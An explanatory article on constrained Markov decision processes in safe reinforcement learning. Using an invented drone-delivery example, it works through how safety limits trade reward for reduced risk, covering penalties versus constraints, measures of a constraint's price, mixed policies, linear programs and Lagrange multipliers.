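# What safety constraints cost an agent: lost reward, longer routes and stricter limits

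## Policies, rewards and safety limits

A safety constraint limits what an artificial agent may do, or how often something harmful may happen, while the agent pursues a goal. Designers usually express the goal as a number, called the reward, which they want to be as high as possible. When the most rewarding action would break the limit, the agent must choose another, which earns less reward and often takes longer. For example, a delivery drone may have to fly around a playground instead of over it. The loss caused by a constraint is the expected reward that the agent gives up in this way. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to train agents under such limits, usually state the problem as a Markov decision process with a constraint.

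### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes one decision after another in a world that chance partly governs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five components:

- a set of states S, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions A;
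- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later rewards against earlier ones.

Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for a charging station on a grid. Each cell is a state, and the four directions are the actions. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, −5 for hitting a wall and −1 for an ordinary step, so short paths score better than long ones. On a slippery floor, the action "right" might move the robot right with probability 0.8, up with 0.1 and down with 0.1.

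"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not help predict the next state and reward. Whether this holds depends on how the designers define the state. Bista gives the counterexample of a robot whose state is only its current camera image. The robot can see identical images while moving at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different places. Adding speed to the state fixes the model.

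The return of a run is its total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward of the first step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. A discount factor near 0 makes the agent short-sighted, while one near 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite on an endless task, but a trip that is sure to end needs no discounting.

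A policy π is the agent's rule of action. It assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. The value of the policy in a state s is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

J(π) is the average of this value over the task's possible starting states, and a reward-optimal policy is one with the highest J(π). Value differs from reward. For example, a step towards the charger has a reward of −1 but may have a high value, because the 10 points follow soon after.

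Many algorithms search for a reward-optimal policy with the Bellman optimality equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best achievable value of a state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. The equation turns a problem about a whole future into a condition on single steps. It also implies that at least one policy that picks a fixed action in each state is best from every starting point, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a technical blog post, notes before turning to constraints.

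### Four routes past a playground

An invented example makes these definitions concrete. A drone has to deliver a parcel, and four routes lead past a playground to the address. Gusts of wind may carry the drone over the playground, with a probability that depends on the route. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and flying over the playground neither ends the trip nor lengthens it. (The theme, though not the numbers, comes from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who study a drone on a similar errand.)

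| Route (invented example) | Steps | Total reward | Chance of flying over the playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −6 | 30% |
| B | 8 | −8 | 10% |
| C | 11 | −11 | 5% |
| D | 12 | −12 | 1% |

A policy here is a choice of route, and its value at any point is minus the number of steps remaining. Route A is the reward-optimal policy. The 30% chance does not affect this, because the reward does not depend on the playground.

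### Why designers keep the limit out of the reward

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty c from the reward whenever the drone flies over the playground. The expected totals then become −6 − 0.3c for route A, −8 − 0.1c for B, −11 − 0.05c for C and −12 − 0.01c for D. Route A scores best while c is below 10, route B between 10 and about 44.4, and route D above that. Route C never comes out on top, since it beats B only if c exceeds 60 and beats D only if c stays below 25. A designer who accepts a risk of 5% and no more wants route C, the shortest that qualifies, and no penalty will select it. Small penalties give a route that is too risky and large ones a trip that is a step longer than necessary. (This holds for a drone that commits to one route; a mixed policy, which picks a route by a weighted coin flip, changes the calculation.)

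*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes the same fault in the training of neural networks. A fixed weighted sum of performance and penalty can reach only the compromises on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. Route C lies off that envelope because, on a chart of steps against risk, a straight line from B to D passes beneath it. Even where a suitable weight exists, it is hard to find, because the weight does not specify the resulting level of risk. In one example the paper reproduces, removing half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs with a weighted penalty and one with a method that used the limit directly. The paper also objects to penalties on grounds of accountability. Raising a risk limit from 1% to 5% visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect and pass for routine tuning.

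*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates an agent's mission, which the reward encodes, from the norms that restrict how the agent may carry it out. In its example, a home-care robot earns reward for quickly finishing three tasks: reminding a person to take medicine, helping them shower and making a simple breakfast. The fastest order may clash with the household's habits, since breakfast usually follows the shower, and medicine follows breakfast except on fasting days. It is easy to write a reward for speed, but hard to write a single reward that also balances all these expectations and leaves the person free to linger over coffee.

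Some researchers doubt that a second quantity is necessary. The reward hypothesis, which *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* attributes to Rich Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. The post challenges the broadest reading of this idea with a theorem that a constrained problem cannot in general be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions. Ramirez and colleagues concede that the correct penalty weight does recover the constrained solution in convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dents, and that a penalty may be the better tool when safety is one preference among several. The choice depends on whether the designers have in mind an exchange rate between safety and reward or a limit on unsafe behaviour. For flights over a playground a limit is more plausible, since few people could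 say how many steps of delay they would accept to avoid one such flight.

### The constrained problem

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the subject the book-length treatment on which later surveys build. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with one or more extra signals and a limit on each. With a single harm signal c(s, a), which measures how much harm an action does in a state, and a limit d, the task is to

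maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected sum of the harm signal under the policy π, with or without discounting. The signal may be an estimate of damage, or simply 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A policy that respects the limit is feasible, and the constrained-optimal policy is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem for runs of fixed maximum length and without discounting, which is the version that suits the drone.

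Designers can also limit the probability of a forbidden event. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

maximise J(π) subject to P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any time) ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the risk limit. A demand that the drone avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75 is thus a risk limit of 0.25. According to Makarova and Abbas, engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components and from a wider study of what is acceptable in the intended use. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain why the threshold is not simply zero: in an uncertain environment, an agent may have no way of avoiding the event in every case.

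For the four routes, the two forms coincide if the harm signal is 1 at the first moment over the playground and 0 otherwise, because the expected harm then equals the probability of a crossing. They differ if the signal counts every step over the playground. A drone with a 10% chance of a crossing that lasts three steps then has an expected harm of 0.3. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of entering an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit on the expected number therefore guarantees the same limit on the probability, but it may also exclude policies that would have met the probability limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation. For a run of T + 1 moments and a risk limit δ, its signal is 1 − δ/(T + 1) at an unsafe moment and −δ/(T + 1) at a safe one. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected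 number of unsafe moments is at most δ, and so the probability of any unsafe moment is also at most δ. The two formulations are not equivalent, because a policy can keep that probability within δ while its expected total is above 0.

Discounting widens the difference between a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of harm, because it gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.9, harm after ten steps counts for only 0.35 as much as harm at the start, although it would be just as bad for a child in the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish their problem from the standard constrained process for this reason, since their limit applies to an undiscounted probability.

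Both forms allow single violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature. A limit on expected harm keeps the average low over many runs but does not prevent overheating in any one of them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes these limits from a hard limit, which must hold at every time step. Torque in a robot arm needs a hard limit because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware.

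A limit on an average also lets harmless runs make up for harmful ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second signal, whose average must not fall below 0. Staying on the left scores 0 on both, and starting on the right scores 1 on both. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay there. If half of the runs start on the right, it can always move. The best policy under a constraint can therefore depend on where runs start, whereas without a constraint it never has to.

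### The word "cost"

Technical papers call the harm signal a "cost". In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which is typical, reward measures how well the agent performs its task and cost measures safety. Readers who take "cost" in its everyday sense will misread the results. Route D has the lowest cost of the four routes in the technical sense, an expected harm of 0.01, but it takes the most steps.

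Calling the limited quantity a "cost" is a convention that is not followed consistently. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) already maximises average reward subject to limits on average cost. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) has no costs and places its limits on "other reward functions". Control engineers often minimise a primary cost subject to limits on auxiliary costs, so they use the same word for both the goal and the harm. The term "harm signal" avoids this ambiguity and leaves "cost" free for its ordinary meaning.

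### Which limits the drone can meet

Each risk limit determines which of the four routes the drone may take. The constrained-optimal policy is the shortest of the allowed routes.

| Risk limit (invented example) | Feasible routes | Constrained-optimal route |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | A, B, C, D | A, 6 steps |
| from 10% to just under 30% | B, C, D | B, 8 steps |
| from 5% to just under 10% | C, D | C, 11 steps |
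| from 1% to just under 5% | D | D, 12 steps |
| below 1% | none | none |

In the last row, no policy meets the limit, however much reward the designers would be willing to give up. General results usually exclude this case. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraints, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves its theorems under the same assumption. In practice, somebody has to check. The check is straightforward with one limit on expected harm. Designers can ignore the mission, find the policy with the least expected harm and compare that harm with the limit. For the drone, this policy is route D, at 1%, so no limit below 1% can be met.

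Having several limits at once can make it much harder to check whether any policy meets them all. The 2020 blog post shows that this check is NP-hard for policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so no known method does it quickly on every large problem. The proof converts a classic hard problem, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, into this check.

Feasibility also depends on which actions the designers include in the model. If the drone could stay on the ground, doing so would meet any risk limit, even zero, but the parcel would not be delivered. The four-route example leaves out that option, and none of its routes meets a 0.5% limit, so the designers would have to find a safer route, loosen the limit or decide not to send the drone.

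## Measuring what a constraint costs

The most direct measure of what a safety limit costs is the difference between two expected rewards. If π\* is a reward-optimal policy and π_c a constrained-optimal one, the price of the constraint is

price = J(π\*) − J(π_c).

For the drone, a 5% risk limit has a price of −6 − (−11) = 5, which means five extra steps. A 10% limit has a price of 2 and a 1% limit a price of 6. A 30% limit costs nothing, because route A already meets it. Below 1% no route qualifies, so there is no constrained-optimal policy and the price is undefined. (All these figures assume that the drone commits to one route, without coin flips.)

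The reward lost to a constraint cannot be negative, because every policy that respects the constraint is also available to an agent without it. This argument requires both policies to be optimal for the same reward, world and starting states, which researchers who train agents by trial and error can rarely guarantee. If a constrained agent outscores an unconstrained one in an experiment, either chance has distorted the scores or training has missed the unconstrained optimum. It is harder to notice when training produces a poor constrained policy, in which case the measured gap includes reward lost through poor training as well as reward lost to the constraint.

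### The price of morality

A related measure comes from work on machines that must follow ethical rules. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, define the price of morality as

ψ = max over s of | V^π_c(s) − V^π\*(s) |.

They compare the values of the two policies in every state and keep the largest difference. In their demonstration, a robot crosses a library modelled as a grid, with a small chance of slipping sideways at each move. The robot has duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people, so it takes a longer path than the shortest one. The largest difference in value is 12.7, or 15.2%.

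The price of a constraint, by contrast, depends only on the states in which trips begin. J averages the values of those states, so the price is an average loss and cannot exceed ψ, the largest loss. The two are equal if every trip begins in the state with the largest loss. This is true of the drone, which chooses a route at the start and then only follows it, so both measures equal 5 under a 5% limit.

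The price of morality and the price of the constraint differ when the largest loss occurs somewhere the agent seldom goes. Suppose a rule bans all flight over the playground, and the drone's usual route avoids it anyway. On one trip in a hundred, a gust carries the drone into a courtyard, from which the way out takes 3 steps across the playground or 23 steps around it. The ban adds 20 steps from the courtyard but an average of only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 steps from the start, so the price of morality is a hundred times the price of the constraint. Discounting can also make the two prices differ. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 20 in a state that the drone is certain to reach after ten steps counts as only about 7 at the start.

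Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, defend the maximum over states as a conservative choice. They mention the mean, median and sum as alternatives, but these can hide a few badly affected states among many unaffected ones. Their experiment shows a drawback of the maximum. They simulated cars merging from two lanes into one, where a car with the right of way chooses whether to let another in and loses a point for every time step until it has merged. One ethical rule required the car to choose actions close to the best total outcome for all drivers. As the researchers loosened this rule's tolerance, the car's policy changed and did better at its task, but over some ranges the price of morality stayed the same because the improvement lay outside the worst-affected state. By contrast, any gain in expected reward, measured from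 the start, lowers the price of a constraint by the same amount.

States that the agent never visits cause a further difficulty. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) computes the best policy by solving for the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. In its driving task, every trip begins at one fixed location. These numbers are all zero for a state that the car never reaches from there, so the solution does not determine what the car would do in that state. If the maximum covers such states, it can depend on an arbitrary choice by the software. Taking the maximum only over states that the constrained policy can reach would avoid this.

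### Detours, changed actions and visit frequencies

Two other measures are the relative loss, which is the lost reward divided by the absolute value of J(π\*), and the detour ratio, which is the length of the constrained route divided by the length of the unconstrained route. At a 5% limit the drone's route grows from 6 to 11 steps, which is a relative loss of 5/6, or 83%, and a detour ratio of 11/6, or 1.83. Each figure can be calculated from the other here only because the drone's reward depends on the number of steps alone. In general, an agent can lose reward without taking a longer route, since it may also obey a limit by slowing down. One of the simulated cars of Svegliato and colleagues kept to the shortest route but drove it more slowly, so it lost reward with a detour ratio of 1.

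A simple way to compare two policies is to count the states in which they choose different actions. If the four routes share only the start and the address, there are 34 positions from which the drone still has to move. Switching from route A to B, C or D changes the action only at the start, which is about 3% of the positions in each case. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) describes this weakness as insensitivity to "doorways", places where a single action decides where the agent ends up.

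The count can also be too high. Two policies may differ in many states and still behave identically if neither reaches those states. Differences along the route may not change the reward either. In a grid world in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), several policies that move only right and down take different paths to the goal, and all of them are optimal. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) offers a better count, which includes a state only if the policies are likely to reach it and their most probable actions there differ and lead to different next states.

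Visit frequencies avoid most of these problems. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define them as

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where the last factor is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s at time t, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of the agent's discounted time that goes into that action in that state. Since expected reward is the sum of these shares multiplied by the rewards, apart from the factor 1 − γ,

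(1 − γ) × price = Σ [ μ_π\*(s, a) − μ_π_c(s, a) ] r(s, a).

The expected reward lost to a constraint is thus the change in visit frequencies, weighted by reward. Policies with equal frequencies have equal expected reward, but policies with very different frequencies may too, as when two routes of the same length pass the playground on opposite sides.

*Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) reduces the frequencies to a single distance using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and lies between 0 and 1. Half the sum of the absolute differences has the same range and is easier to work out by hand. Without discounting, route A spends 1/6 of its steps in each of six states and route C spends 1/11 in each of eleven. They share only the start, so the distance between them by this second measure is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91.

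| Risk limit (invented example) | Route | Price in steps | Detour ratio | Relative loss | States with a changed action | Distance between visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 1 of 34 | 0.88 |
| 5% | C | 5 | 1.83 | 83% | 1 of 34 | 0.91 |
| 1% | D | 6 | 2.00 | 100% | 1 of 34 | 0.92 |

Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% triples the lost reward, but it barely changes the distance between visit frequencies and leaves the number of changed actions the same. Even the strictest limit looks trivial if we count changed actions, although visit frequencies suggest an almost complete change of behaviour under even the loosest of the three limits.

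*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows that the distance between any two policies' state frequencies is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between their action choices, a factor of 9 when γ is 0.9. There is no bound in the other direction, because two policies can act differently in every state and still have the same state frequencies if all actions lead to the same next states.

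The choice of distance affects how well agents perform. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards and penalised them for departing from a trusted policy. In tasks including traffic control, pandemic response and blood-glucose control, agents did better on the true goal when the penalty was based on visit frequencies rather than action probabilities.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) points out that even equal visit frequencies do not guarantee the same trips. Suppose a drone passes two junctions, and turning left at either takes it over a different corner of the playground. One drone flips a coin at the first junction and turns the same way at both. Another flips a new coin at each. Both fly over each corner on half of their trips, but the chance of crossing at least one corner is 1/2 for the first drone and 3/4 for the second. The distance between their visit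 frequencies is zero, yet a 50% limit on the chance of crossing the playground would allow only the first drone.

### Percentages and the zero of the reward scale

The relative loss of 83% would change if the drone also earned points for delivering the parcel, even if it flew the same routes with the same delay. With a delivery reward of 100 points, route A scores 94 and route C scores 89. The 5% limit still lowers the score by 5 points, but the relative loss falls to 5/94, or about 5%. In general, a delivery reward of k gives a relative loss of 5/|k − 6|. The relative loss is 125% when k = 10 and undefined when k = 6, because route A then scores zero.

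The delivery reward has no effect on behaviour here, because every route earns it once. A bonus for each step could change behaviour. If each step earned 2 points and lost 1, the longest route would score best. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the absolute loss from 5 to 50 but leaves the relative loss unchanged. An absolute loss therefore means little without its unit, and a percentage means little unless zero on the reward scale has a definite meaning.

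The 83% and 5% figures are both correct, but they are measured from different zero points. When the reward counts only steps, zero means arriving instantly, and 83% is the increase in flying time. When a delivery earns 100, zero is what the drone earns by staying on the ground, and 5% is the share of the delivery's net benefit lost to the limit. Svegliato and colleagues report the losses in their driving task as percentages of the unconstrained policy's value. Because their reward is based on travel time, these percentages are easy to read as added time, but they shouldn't be compared with percentages from a task that awards points for success.

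To compare different tasks, researchers can divide the lost reward by J(π\*) − J(π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy such as staying on the ground. Shifting or rescaling the reward doesn't change the resulting share, as long as the task stays the same. The share depends on the reference policy, so researchers have to report which one they used. The detour ratio needs no reference policy because length has a natural zero.

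### The harm prevented

Lost reward measures only a constraint's effect on the mission. Over a thousand deliveries, a 5% limit adds 5,000 steps and reduces the expected number of trips over the playground from 300 to 50. The lost reward reflects the added steps but not the 250 prevented crossings, so a large loss is not enough to show that a limit is too strict.

One could object that a constraint reduces reward only because the reward is incomplete. If the designers had included everything they care about, the reward-optimal policy would already behave acceptably, and the constraint would not lower its reward. Makarova and Abbas cite Abel and colleagues as advocates of using ordinary reinforcement learning, without separate constraints, to solve ethical dilemmas.

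If the drone's reward treats a crossing as equal to 20 steps of delay, the four routes score −12, −10, −12 and −12.2. Route B is now the best, and a 10% limit doesn't lower the drone's score. A 5% limit still lowers it by 2, because it forces the drone from route B to route C. When the reward includes the harm, a limit that lowers the best available score is inconsistent with the designers' valuation of harm, so one of the two needs correcting.

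### Duties derived from an optimal policy

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) describes expected act utilitarianism, a version of deontic logic that defines duty in terms of reward. Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher expected value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A. When value is a discounted sum of rewards, the optimal actions are exactly those that satisfy the Bellman equation. Using the logic does not require accepting utilitarian ethics, despite its name.

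The paper illustrates the definition with an agent choosing between two actions. The first leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 5, so its expected value is 7.5. The second leads to a further choice between a certain 7 and a gamble worth 6.8 on average, so its value is 7. Only the first action is optimal. Condition B holds in both of its outcomes, so the agent ought to ensure B. Condition H holds only in the outcome worth 10, so the agent has no duty to ensure H, but it does have a duty to make H at least 50% likely.

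In this logic an agent never has contradictory duties or a duty it cannot fulfil. Its duties are whatever the optimal actions guarantee, so fulfilling them loses no reward. When the reward counts steps, Route A is the drone's only optimal choice, so the drone "ought" to reach the address in six steps and also "ought" to make a flight over the playground at least 30% likely. This is better understood as a description of what maximizing the reward entails than as a moral duty.

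Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the logic this way to find out what a reward function implies. Their program finds the optimal first actions, builds a model for each one, and checks whether a proposed statement holds in every model. They imagine a designer who confirms that a nurse robot is obliged to help a patient, but is surprised to find that it is also obliged to sometimes speed away afterwards.

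Makarova and Abbas adapt the logic to agents with constraints by distinguishing two rewards. An explicit reward describes the mission, and an implicit one, which nobody writes down, underlies the norm. An agent respects the norm by acting optimally for the implicit reward. Its task is to choose, among all policies that do so, the one that earns the most mission reward. On this account, an agent that follows the norm loses no implicit reward, and any reward it loses to the constraint is mission reward.

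The implicit reward may not exist in the usual step-by-step form. Makarova and Abbas point to proofs that some requirements about the order of events cannot be expressed as such a reward, and they suspect the same of the probabilistic requirements they study. Designers would then have to assign a value to each whole course of events, so they would need a criterion for which courses are good. They would have to state that criterion as a logical formula, but the logic was supposed to derive duties from values. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity and work directly with the formula.

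### The difficulty of writing a complete reward

Designers still use separate constraints largely because it is hard to write a reward that balances every expectation, as with the home-care robot. Svegliato and colleagues add that a small change to the reward can change behaviour greatly. Neufeld and colleagues say that assigning rewards and punishments event by event is extremely tedious, if possible at all, and that the result is hard for people to understand.

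Svegliato and colleagues had seven experts in planning and robotics make a simulated car obey the same rules in two ways, by editing the reward and by defining a constraint, in random order. The rules allowed the car, at most once per trip on average, to drive fast in light pedestrian traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic, and they banned driving fast in heavy traffic. All the policies produced with constraints met the rules and were optimal for the task. Most of those produced by editing the reward either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. The experts worked for an average of 24 minutes with constraints and 45 minutes with reward edits.

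This is some evidence that constraints are easier to get right, but the study was small and was run by the developers of the constraint method. The rules were also already worded as limits, which suited that method. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, because designers must specify the right constraints instead of the right reward. The study is not evidence against this objection, since the experimenters had already decided which kinds of driving to restrict and how often to allow them.

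## How the price rises as the limit is tightened

A limit on how often an agent may do something harmful always contains a number, and the price of the constraint depends on that number. Let R(d) be the highest expected reward an agent can earn while keeping its expected harm at or below d. The price curve plots

price(d) = J(π\*) − R(d)

against the limit d. For the drone, d is the risk limit and the price is the number of extra steps.

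By this definition, the price is zero as long as a reward-optimal policy meets the limit, which for the drone means any limit of 30% or more. The price never falls as the limit tightens, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The curve ends at the lowest harm that any policy can achieve, which is 1% for the drone. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) sets the best reward to minus infinity for any stricter limit, which makes the price infinite there.

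If the drone commits to one route, the trip length rises in jumps as the limit is tightened, from 6 steps to 8, 11 and then 12. Lowering the limit from 10% to 9.9% adds three steps, while lowering it further to 5% adds none. The layout of the routes determines where these jumps occur.

### Mixed policies

A drone that may choose its route at random can do better. A mixed policy picks one of several policies by a weighted coin flip at the start and then follows it. Suppose the drone takes route B with probability 4/9 and route D with probability 5/9. Its chance of crossing the playground is 4/9 × 10% + 5/9 × 1% = 5%, and its expected trip length is 4/9 × 8 + 5/9 × 12 = 10.22 steps. Route C has the same risk but takes 11 steps, so the coin flip lowers the price of a 5% limit from 5 to 4.22. (Parents might object that the drone still takes a 10% risk on four trips out of nine.)

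| Risk limit (invented example) | Best single route | Best mixed policy | Expected steps with mixing | Price with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A, 6 steps | A | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | B, 8 steps | 1/2 A, 1/2 B | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | B, 8 steps | B | 8 | 2 |
| 7% | C, 11 steps | 2/3 B, 1/3 D | 9.33 | 3.33 |
| 5% | C, 11 steps | 4/9 B, 5/9 D | 10.22 | 4.22 |
| 3% | D, 12 steps | 2/9 B, 7/9 D | 11.11 | 5.11 |
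| 1% | D, 12 steps | D | 12 | 6 |

If the agent may mix policies, the staircase becomes two straight lines, and the one at the stricter limits is steeper. With mixed policies, the curve of lost reward against the limit is convex for any constrained Markov decision process, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

The proof uses only the fact that a coin flip averages both reward and harm. Take two limits d₁ and d₂ that can be met, with constrained-optimal policies π₁ and π₂. Follow π₁ with probability w and π₂ with probability 1 − w. The expected harm is then at most wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂, and the expected reward is wR(d₁) + (1 − w)R(d₂). The best policy for the averaged limit must do at least as well, so

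R(wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂) ≥ wR(d₁) + (1 − w)R(d₂).

Subtracting both sides from J(π\*) reverses the inequality, so the lost reward is convex in the limit. The argument also works for limits on the probability of a forbidden event, since a coin flip between two policies averages their probabilities of the event in the same way.

Each further point of tightening therefore loses the agent at least as much reward as the one before. Tightening the drone's limit by 20 points, from 30% to 10%, adds 2 steps to its route, and tightening it by another 9 points, to 1%, adds 4 more. If designers know the lost reward at only two limits, they can draw a straight line through those points. Because the curve is convex, the line never underestimates the loss between the two limits and never overestimates it beyond them. The drone takes 0 extra steps at 30% and 2 at 10%, and extending that line to 5% gives 2.5 extra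 steps, while the true figure is 4.22. Designers who have only used loose limits can therefore underestimate how much reward a strict one loses.

These results are for policies that are exactly optimal. Training may find a good policy for one limit and a poor one for the next, so a curve drawn from trained agents might not be convex, or even rise steadily.

### The linear program over visit frequencies

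Four routes are easy to list, but most problems have far too many policies to compare one by one. Researchers instead solve for the visit frequencies μ(s, a), the share of its discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Expected reward and expected harm are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the task becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, give a version that they trace to Altman. With a harm signal c and a limit d, it reads

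maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d;
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′;
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Here ρ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in state s′. The second condition balances the time spent in each state against the runs that start there and the arrivals from other states. Without it, the program could assign all the agent's time to the most rewarding state, even if the agent couldn't reach it. Under the policy given by the solution, the agent takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

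Every condition is linear, so the average of two permitted sets of frequencies is also permitted. Paternain and colleagues use this to prove convexity without an initial coin flip. The averaged frequencies belong to a policy that may choose randomly along the way and has the same expected reward and harm as the mixed policy.

With one limit, very little randomness is necessary. A linear program that has a solution of this kind always has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of non-zero frequencies is at most the number of visited states plus one for the limit. Every visited state needs at least one action, so at most one state can have two. For the drone this state is the start. Its routes share no other state, so the program reduces to choosing a weight for each route:

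minimise 6w_A + 8w_B + 11w_C + 12w_D

subject to 0.30w_A + 0.10w_B + 0.05w_C + 0.01w_D ≤ d,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. At d = 0.05 the solution is w_B = 4/9 and w_D = 5/9.

Limiting the probability of a crossing generally requires an extra step, because visit frequencies do not determine that probability, as the example of the drones at the two junctions showed. Designers can add to the state a record of whether a crossing has already happened, so that the harm signal counts only the first one.

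### The marginal price

The marginal price is the extra reward lost per unit of tightening, which is the slope of the price curve. Going from route A to route B adds 2 steps and lowers the chance of a crossing by 0.20, or 10 extra steps per crossing prevented. Going from B to D adds 4 steps and lowers the chance by 0.09, or 44.4 extra steps per crossing prevented. Over a thousand deliveries, the first change adds 2,000 steps and prevents 200 crossings on average, while the second adds 4,000 steps and prevents 90.

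This rate also appears as the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. The Lagrangian adds to the reward a charge of λ for every unit of harm above the limit, and a credit at the same rate for harm below it:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

A policy that meets the limit incurs no charge, so the highest value of L over all policies is at least R(d). Every choice of λ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward a constrained agent can get. Under the 5% limit with λ = 30, the highest value is −9.5, reached by route B, so no permitted policy can average fewer than 9.5 steps. At λ = 44.4, the highest value is −10.22, which the mix of B and D achieves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the multiplier at the optimum a "shadow price", the rate at which the best value would improve if the constraint were relaxed.

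Such a λ exists because the price curve is convex. This makes R concave, so some straight line touches its graph at d and never passes below it. Let λ be the slope of this line. Then R(d′) ≤ R(d) + λ(d′ − d) for every limit d′. A policy with harm d′ earns at most R(d′), so its value of L is at most R(d). The smallest upper bound therefore equals R(d), which is called strong duality or a zero duality gap. For a drone that must commit to one route, the gap is 0.78 steps, the difference between the 11 steps of route C and the bound of 10.22.

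The curve has a corner at a 10% limit. Loosening the limit slightly saves 10 steps per extra crossing, but tightening it adds 44.4 steps per crossing prevented. Any multiplier from 10 to 44.4 is correct there, so a single figure reported by software could mislead designers about the effect of tightening.

For larger changes, the multipliers at the two limits give lower and upper bounds on the loss. Let λ(d) be the multiplier at limit d. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves that tightening the limit from d to d − e loses at least λ(d)e, and *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that it loses at most λ(d − e)e. When the drone's limit goes from 12% to 8%, for example, the loss must be between 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 and 0.04 × 44.4 = 1.78 steps, and the actual loss is 1.09 steps.

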